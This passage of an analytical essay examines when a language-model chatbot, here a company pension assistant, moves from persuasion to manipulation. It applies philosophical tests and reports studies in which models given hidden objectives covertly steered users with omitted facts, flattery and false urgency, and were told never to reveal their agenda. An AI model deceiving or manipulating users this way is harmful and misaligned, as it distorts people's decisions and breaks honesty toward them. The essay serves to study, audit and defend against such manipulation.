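People draw different conclusions from an adviser's silence than from a lawyer's. When a patient asks his surgeon about an operation and she tells him three good things about it, he will probably assume that she would have mentioned any serious drawback. He is right to assume this about a good surgeon, since he consults her partly to learn of such drawbacks. If she leaves them out to get his agreement, she relies on that assumption to make him believe, falsely, that the operation has no serious drawbacks, even though everything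 she said is true.

This makes a selective adviser much more like a palterer than a selective lawyer is. The same three facts can leave a juror's confidence at 50% and raise a patient's to 89%, and the adviser benefits from the difference. A selection of true arguments can therefore be manipulative, even if every statement is accurate and every reason is good. Whether it is depends largely on whether the speaker relies on the listener to mistake it for a balanced account.

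One could object that readers are responsible for their own assumptions and should expect a company's chatbot to favour the company. This objection has some force when the company's interest is obvious, as a car dealer's is, but less when the speaker invites trust. Many participants in Google DeepMind's experiments rated a model with a hidden goal as balanced, and people have little reason to see a chatbot as a salesman when it will also explain a tax form or help with a letter.

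Some cases fall between the two roles. A doctor who is sure that a treatment is safe might mention only its benefits because she thinks a list of rare side effects would frighten her patient needlessly. She does not want him to have a false view of the treatment, and he might agree with her if he knew everything. But he has asked for advice on his own decision, and he may care more about one of those side effects than she expects. A violinist, for instance, might refuse a drug with a small risk of trembling hands that most patients would accept. The doctor could avoid the problem by saying there are rare side effects and asking whether he wants to hear about them.

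### Is it enough to disclose the goal?

If the problem is that the employee wrongly presumes the chatbot is balanced, the employer could correct that presumption. The chatbot could say at the start that its job is to encourage people to join the plan and that it will give only reasons in favour. The employee could then treat its arguments as she would treat a lawyer's. A label such as "your company's pension assistant" would be too vague, because a pension assistant might also be there to give impartial help.

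A clear notice removes one kind of deception, but it doesn't give the employee the missing facts. In the savings example, an employee who knows that any seller could produce three favourable facts stays at 50%, where she began. She avoids a mistake but learns nothing about whether the product suits her. If the product has four adverse facts and two favourable ones, the full evidence would lower her estimate to 20%, but she can't learn that from the notice alone.

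People may also fail to discount an argument enough after learning that it is one-sided. Many players in the disclosure game trusted silence too much, and American voters who knew that a model would try to persuade them still moved toward its candidate. That movement shows that a one-sided argument keeps much of its influence even when its purpose is disclosed. It does not prove that the voters were too trusting, because some of it may have been a reasonable response to new facts.

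Besides disclosure, a jury has other protections: an opponent argues the other side, a judge can exclude misleading evidence, and in many countries prosecutors must hand over evidence that would help the defence. An employee alone with a chatbot has none of these protections. Her employer could imitate them by letting her talk to a second chatbot that argues against joining, but few employees would want to talk to both.

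Bovens's distinction between type and token transparency helps explain why disclosure works better for some distortions than for others. If a notice discloses that the chatbot favours enrolment, the employee knows what kind of influence to expect, but she must still spot each use of it. She can notice the word "just" in "just $8,900" and see that the good points come first. But she cannot detect a missing fact by reading carefully, because nothing in the text marks its absence. She would need to know about it already or look it up elsewhere.

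The employee can, however, ask the chatbot for the strongest reasons against joining, which she could not do with a label or an advertisement. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers were far more likely to reveal the fault when buyers asked direct questions, though some lied, and buyers who did not ask never learned about it. But the chatbot's reply might be another palter, and an employee who has no reason to doubt the chatbot may never think of asking.

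The employee wouldn't need to ask if the employer had the chatbot state its goal and give the main facts on both sides. The chatbot could still recommend the plan and explain why. JANUS suggests that instructions can bring models closer to this. Giannouris and colleagues told two of the smaller models to keep their goal but to cover every fact without softening or amplifying it. The shift in wording fell by almost two-thirds in both, from 0.185 to 0.065 in one and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. The shift in ordering halved in one model and reversed slightly in the other. An employer who gave such an instruction would probably enrol fewer people than one who let the chatbot select facts freely. If the employer accepted that, it would be some evidence that she wanted her staff to decide for themselves.

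## Which tests still separate persuasion from manipulation when a language model is speaking?

Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot whether she should join the pension plan. The facts are the same as before. The employer's matching contributions, the tax relief and her freedom to leave are reasons to join. The fund's high fees, the penalty for early withdrawal and her credit card debt are reasons not to. A language model could give her any of these four answers:

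- A balanced answer gives all six facts, says that the debt probably matters most, and suggests that she start with a small contribution while she pays it off.
- A one-sided answer with the goal disclosed begins by saying that the employer wants more people to join and that the chatbot will give only reasons in favour. It then gives the three favourable facts.
- A one-sided answer with the goal hidden gives the same three facts in the same words, but without the notice.
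- A flattering and urgent answer also gives the three facts and hides the goal. It adds that she is obviously better with money than most of her colleagues, and that every day she waits costs her matching contributions she will never get back.

In the last three cases, the employer has told the chatbot to raise enrolment. The table applies eight tests to the four answers. Most of the tests are based on the accounts of manipulation and the defenses of nudging described earlier. "Pass" means the test gives no reason to call the answer manipulative. The verdicts are inferences, since nobody has judged these particular answers.

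| Test | Balanced | One-sided, goal disclosed | One-sided, goal hidden | Flattering and urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engages deliberation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Doubtful: it gives reasons but hurries her |
| True content | Pass | Pass | Pass | Doubtful: the chatbot has no grounds for the praise |
| No hidden influence | Pass | Pass, though she cannot see which facts are missing | Fail | Fail: she can see the praise but not the goal |
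| No faulty mental state | Pass, if she weighs the facts well | Depends on how far she discounts the argument | Probably fail, unless the plan suits her anyway | Probably fail, for the same reason |
| Influencer's intent | Pass | Pass, if the employer wants her to know it is one-sided | Depends on whose intent counts | Depends on whose intent counts |
| Care about revealing reasons | Pass | Probably fail: the facts are there for their effect | Fail | Fail |
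| Benefit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Later endorsement | Likely | Possible | Likely, if she never learns of the goal | Likely, if she never learns of the goal |

Only the test for hidden influence clearly separates the disclosed goal from the hidden one. Klenk's test, which depends on whether the speaker cares about revealing the listener's reasons, is the only one that separates the balanced answer from all the others.

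### Tests that a fluent argument can pass

The deliberation test works well for a subliminal message, or for a default that applies to someone who never opens the envelope, but it works badly for a language model, whose arguments can persuade an employee only if she reads and understands them. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. But the employee can scrutinise only the evidence she has, and three sound reasons for joining will withstand scrutiny even if fees she hasn't been told about make the plan a bad choice.

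People who do challenge a chatbot also tend to dispute its advice rather than question its motives. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a model that was secretly steering them toward something harmful. About half saw labels that exposed the model's tactics and motives. People in this group disputed the content of the advice in 28% of their 1,927 messages but confronted the model's motives in fewer than 5%, even though the labels had disclosed those motives. In about 40%, they carried on without any resistance.

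Checking whether the model's statements are true is worthwhile because it would catch an invented deadline or a false figure. But the one-sided answer would pass, and the flattering one would mostly pass, since waiting really does cost the employee matching contributions. The remark about waiting misleads her only by suggesting that she has no time to find out about the fees.

The test for hidden influence has a different weakness, which Klenk noticed in the case of the car salesman. Its result depends on how alert the listener is. If a company's chatbot gave the same one-sided answer to a thousand employees, then by this test it would manipulate those who suspected nothing and only try to manipulate the rest. An auditor who read the answer could not tell how many employees were in each group.

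Noggle's test for a faulty mental state also depends on the reader. The three favourable facts could make one employee far too confident in the plan and bring another, whom it suits very well, close to the right level of confidence. The test can help show how an answer affected a particular person, but a developer deciding what a chatbot may say to everyone also needs something else.

### Benefit and approval

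When the chatbot answers, neither the employee nor her employer knows whether the answer will benefit her. She may learn what the fees cost her only when she retires. She could choose badly after a balanced answer or, by luck, choose well after a flattering one. Researchers can't easily measure benefit either. Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, partly because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical.

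Approval is easier to measure, but it may only show that the influence worked. In Smith and colleagues' study, the researchers told the model to pursue a harmful goal, then participants rated how good its intentions were on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.0 among participants who saw no labels and 3.5 among those who saw them.

The researchers then told everyone what the model had been trying to do, and both groups lowered their ratings of its advice. The group without labels lowered them more on three of five measures, so some of their approval had depended on not knowing the model's aim. But this group still rated the advice higher than the other group did. Some of the model's influence may have lasted after the disclosure, or people who had seen the labels during the conversation may have had more time to notice the advice's flaws.

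Approval is therefore better evidence if people give it after hearing about the goal and the missing facts, as in the disclosure test described earlier.

### Whose intention counts?

An employer who tells a chatbot to raise enrolment intends to influence her staff, but it is much less clear whether the chatbot intends anything. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. In their 2022 survey of the field, Fleur Jongepier and Klenk use her example to introduce the view that only a being capable of intentions can manipulate. If that is right and language models have no intentions, the chatbot is only a tool, and any manipulation is done by the people who built or instructed it.

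Some philosophers require a more specific intention. On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of an ideal for belief, desire or emotion. An employer who sincerely thinks that everybody should join the plan may have no such aim, so the one-sided answer with a hidden goal might not count as manipulation on this account. It would be strange if overconfidence about her own pension plan excused her.

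In *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson look for an account of manipulation that does not depend on whether machines have intentions. They consider three approaches.

The first approach defines manipulation by the influence itself. Barnhill's definition, for example, describes what happens to the victim and leaves out the manipulator's state of mind. But such a definition may count too many things as manipulation. Pepp and her co-authors imagine Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, a groundless fear and a pointless desire to step around it, but it does not manipulate her.

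To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues add the condition that something a person or machine does can be manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to have that sort of influence. The mud fails this condition because its tendency to frighten people like Jane does not explain why it is there. By contrast, Facebook's advertising algorithm shows a user a particular advertisement partly because she is likely to click on it. The condition also covers Joan, whose extravagant gifts make her relatives feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this.

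This condition applies naturally to language models. In the British political experiments, some models sent whichever reply another model predicted would be most persuasive. That reply reached the participant because of its expected effect, though nobody intended to send those particular words. The employer's chatbot meets the condition if it leaves out the fees because such answers raised enrolment during training, but not if it leaves them out because nobody gave it the fee schedule.

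Pepp and colleagues' condition is not enough to identify manipulation, and they do not claim that it is. A doctor who warns a smoker partly because warnings tend to make people stop meets the condition, but she is not manipulating him. To explain what is wrong with manipulative influence, Pepp and colleagues would combine their condition with an account such as Barnhill's.

The second approach is to call machines manipulative without meaning it literally, as people say a thermometer tells them the temperature. This could help people predict what a chatbot will do, or prompt them to ask who is responsible for it and whether to regulate it. Pepp and colleagues admit that such talk might just confuse people.

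They find the third approach most promising, which is to choose the concept of manipulation that best serves our purposes. If we want to prevent repeated damage to people's judgment, they argue, we should drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Regulators could then examine what a system does and what keeps it doing so, without guessing at anyone's state of mind. In a Cardiff University blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, the same philosophers say they are optimistic about revising the concept this way. Otherwise, they add, we may have to admit that we don't really know what we mean when we call algorithms manipulative.

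This is a good argument for regulators, but an employee who feels manipulated may also want to know whom to blame. In another chapter of the same book, Nyholm suggests that technologies can relate to people in "manipulation-like ways" and that humans and technologies can manipulate people as a team. The flattering answer fits this description well, since the employer supplied the goal and the model supplied the flattery.

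Klenk's carelessness test is easier to apply to a chatbot than Noggle's 1996 test, because it doesn't require a wish to mislead. A system whose only target is enrolment will tell an employee about reasons relevant to her choice only when doing so helps to enrol her. Even if a system with no concerns can't be careless, the employer who set its target can be. Klenk goes further in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, arguing that manipulated behaviour is explained by an injustice, which need not involve anyone's intention. On that view even a tool can manipulate people, though we then have to decide what the employee was owed.

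Responsibility depends partly on who introduced each part of the influence. If the employer wrote "praise them and tell them to hurry" into the instructions, she is mainly responsible for the flattering answer. If she wrote only "raise enrolment", the developer who trained the model shares the responsibility. The second case is realistic, because in Google DeepMind's experiments the model given only a covert goal still used some manipulative cues. The employer is still responsible for hiding the goal and for failing to check what the chatbot told her staff.

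Sometimes a model will manipulate people even though nobody asked it to. Smith and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences can reward it for agreeing with them, which may teach it to flatter. Developers can still be responsible for a tendency they did not want, especially once they know about it.

### Comparing answers

Nobody can tell a model's intentions from one answer, but testers can change its instructions and compare the answers. For example, they can ask it to argue the other side. If the chatbot argues just as convincingly against joining, the employee should not treat the fluency of its first argument as evidence that joining is wise.

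This test shows how much to trust a model's fluency, but it does not identify manipulation, since a good lawyer could also argue either side. A model that argues much better for one side may be biased, or that side may have better evidence. For example, an honest case for spending one's pension on lottery tickets should be weak.

A more useful test is whether the model's advice changes with the goal of the organisation that deploys it. In an invented example, testers write profiles of 100 imaginary employees, and independent advisers decide that the plan suits 60 of them. When the chatbot is given no goal, it recommends joining to 54 of those 60 and to 4 of the other 40, so 54 of its 58 recommendations to join, or 93%, are right.

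The testers now tell the chatbot to raise enrolment. It recommends joining to all 60 employees whom the plan suits, but also to 36 of the other 40. The recommendation is right in 60 of 96 cases, or about 63%. An employee who knew only that the plan suits 60% of staff would already be 60% confident that it suits her, so she learns almost nothing from being told to join. The chatbot's advice now depends much more on what her employer wants than on her own circumstances.

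This is a testable version of the complaint that manipulators don't track reasons. Testers can measure how much a recommendation depends on an employee's debts and savings without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind. JANUS made a simpler comparison of this kind, between summaries written with and without a goal.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that manipulative tactics also vary with instructions. The study tested 13 models on 1,000 invented scenarios, giving each model an objective hidden from the user. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and a version of GPT-4o scored the conversation for 15 manipulative strategies, each from 0 to 10. Further tests on one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, found that both harmful and benign instructions strongly affected its tactics.

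Four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged more than 30 out of 150 points for manipulation. All four were among the five models with the highest general capability scores. The other, GPT-5.4, scored lower for manipulation, which suggests that greater capability need not bring more manipulation. Scores were higher for advice about purchases, life plans and civic issues than for emotional support.

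These scores are weak evidence of what would happen to a real employee, because a model played the user. The judging model also read the private reasoning that the tested models wrote before each reply, so a score could reflect a plan that the user never saw. The sensitivity to instructions is more informative, because it suggests that an employer can reduce manipulation by changing the instructions, but also that a chatbot that behaves well under one set may behave badly under another.

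Comparing a model's answers under different goals cannot settle every case. If the model discloses its goal, its answers ought to change when the goal does, and the difference is not manipulation if the listener knows what to expect. The test would also miss a bias that stays the same whatever the deployer wants. For example, a model might favour a certain type of fund because of its training. The employee cannot run the test herself, since she sees only one set of answers. Her employer, the developer or an outside auditor would have to do it.

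### What counts as a balanced answer?

No answer can include everything, so an auditor comparing a one-sided answer with a balanced one needs a standard of balance. The simplest is to give equal numbers of facts on each side. This works for the employee's six facts, three of which favour joining, but not for a product with five good features and one bad one. In the earlier savings example, each favourable fact doubled the odds and each adverse fact halved them. By the same rule, all six facts about the product would support 94% confidence, but a reader who heard one fact from each side and took them at face value would stay at 50%.

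A more accurate standard would be that an answer should leave a reader about as confident as all the relevant facts would. But by this standard, the chatbot should sometimes leave out a product's only drawback. If it has room for only three facts about the product with one bad feature, three favourable facts would bring the reader to 89% confidence. Two favourable facts and the adverse one would bring her to only 67%, which is further from where all the facts would leave her.

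That seems wrong, because the drawback might be decisive for her. Someone who may need the money next year should hear about the withdrawal penalty even if the plan is good for most people. The chatbot can meet both requirements by summarising the facts it leaves out. It could say that most of the evidence favours the product, give one or two reasons, and then describe the main drawback and whom it affects.

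With three equally weighty facts on each side, no selection of three leaves a reader at 50%. A two-to-one split leaves her at 67% or 33%. A short answer therefore has to mention an even number of facts or say that the case is evenly divided. In reality the facts will not have equal weight, and how much each one matters depends on the employee. The chatbot has to ask whether she has expensive debts before it can weigh them.

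A balanced answer can also include a recommendation. The one in the table suggests a small contribution, and the employee can see which facts led to that advice. If she cares more about having cash now, she can weigh the same facts differently. Political questions are harder because people disagree about which facts are relevant and how much they matter. A chatbot that discusses tax policy may have to explain what each side thinks is important instead of trying to calculate a neutral position.

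### Legal and company definitions

Lawmakers and companies need a usable definition of manipulation before philosophers agree on one. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when these practices cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues also say that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, like the ban, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

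Google DeepMind's researchers use a wider definition, based on a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They distinguish the harm in this process from any harmful outcome, and consider the process pro tanto harmful even if it fails to change the person's mind.

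They give two practical reasons for this choice. Before release, a developer can observe what a model says but not what will happen to the people who later use it. Small harms to many individuals could also add up to a large harm to society. Both reasons apply to a pension chatbot that talks to thousands of employees, each of whom may lose only a little.

Two definitions from the experiments above depend more on secrecy. Yue and colleagues define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses deliberation in order to move people toward a predefined goal. Smith and colleagues say an AI system manipulates a person when it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that person. The table shows what each definition seems to imply about the three answers that aim to raise enrolment.

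| Definition | One-sided, goal disclosed | One-sided, goal hidden | Flattering and urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Not without significant harm | Not without significant harm | Not without significant harm |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Probably not: the goal is transparent | Probably, if the selection misrepresents the plan | Yes, if the praise and haste weaken her reasoning |
| Yue and colleagues | No: the influence is not covert | Yes, if the omissions interfere with her deliberation | Yes, if the praise and haste interfere with her deliberation |
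| Smith and colleagues | No: she knows the objective | Yes | Yes |

A definition can also cover more than the measure researchers use with it. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, which rules out the answer with a hidden goal. But none of the eight cues they counted covers three true facts given without the drawbacks. The cues include false urgency but not flattery, so their judging model might not flag a compliment either.

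Akbulut and colleagues report that developers have begun to mention harmful manipulation, or related ideas, in public documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. A rule against inventing deadlines is easier to check than a rule against bypassing reason. But a list of forbidden tactics will miss a model that gets the same result by choosing which facts to present, so developers also need to test whether the model's advice changes with the deployer's goal.

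### Showing people the tactics

Smith and colleagues' experiment is the best direct evidence on what happens when people can see a model's tactics. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful objective related to a topic the participant chose, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. It could use 17 manipulative tactics and had instructions never to reveal its agenda.

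After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small labels then marked each reply that used a tactic, and participants could open a reply to see the phrase, an explanation of the tactic, and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 participants talked to the same model without this help. Everyone rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

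The labels reduced people's average shift toward the belief the model was promoting from 15.3 points to 3.3, a 78% drop. People who saw the labels also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.3. The labels had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the advice than on whether they thought the model ethical.

This suggests that much of the model's influence depended on people not recognising it, as the hidden-influence account would predict. Disclosure did less to protect the American voters described earlier, but the studies differ too much to compare directly. The voters knew in general terms that the model was trying to persuade them, while Smith and colleagues' participants saw particular tactics and motives, and the model in that study was pursuing a harmful goal.

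Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative model, so the results don't show whether the labels helped people judge its arguments or simply made them distrust whatever it said. To find out, researchers would also have to show warnings to people who were getting honest advice. A warning that led an employee to ignore good advice about her pension would not protect her. The researchers also tested the notice, labels and explanations together in a single session, so they can't say which part helped or whether people would eventually ignore the warnings.

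A practical problem is that the model itself supplied the labels. Before each reply, it had to plan which tactic and incentive to use, and the interface showed this plan to the participant. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies separately and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11.

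If researchers who know the list of tactics cannot agree on which ones a reply uses, an employee reading it alone will find it even harder to tell. The developer or employer would have to provide access for a tool that reads the model's plan, and an employer who is hiding her goal has little reason to do so. An auditor who could change the chatbot's instructions could ask the employee's question again without the instruction to raise enrolment, and see whether the answer mentioned the fees. She would not need to label individual replies.
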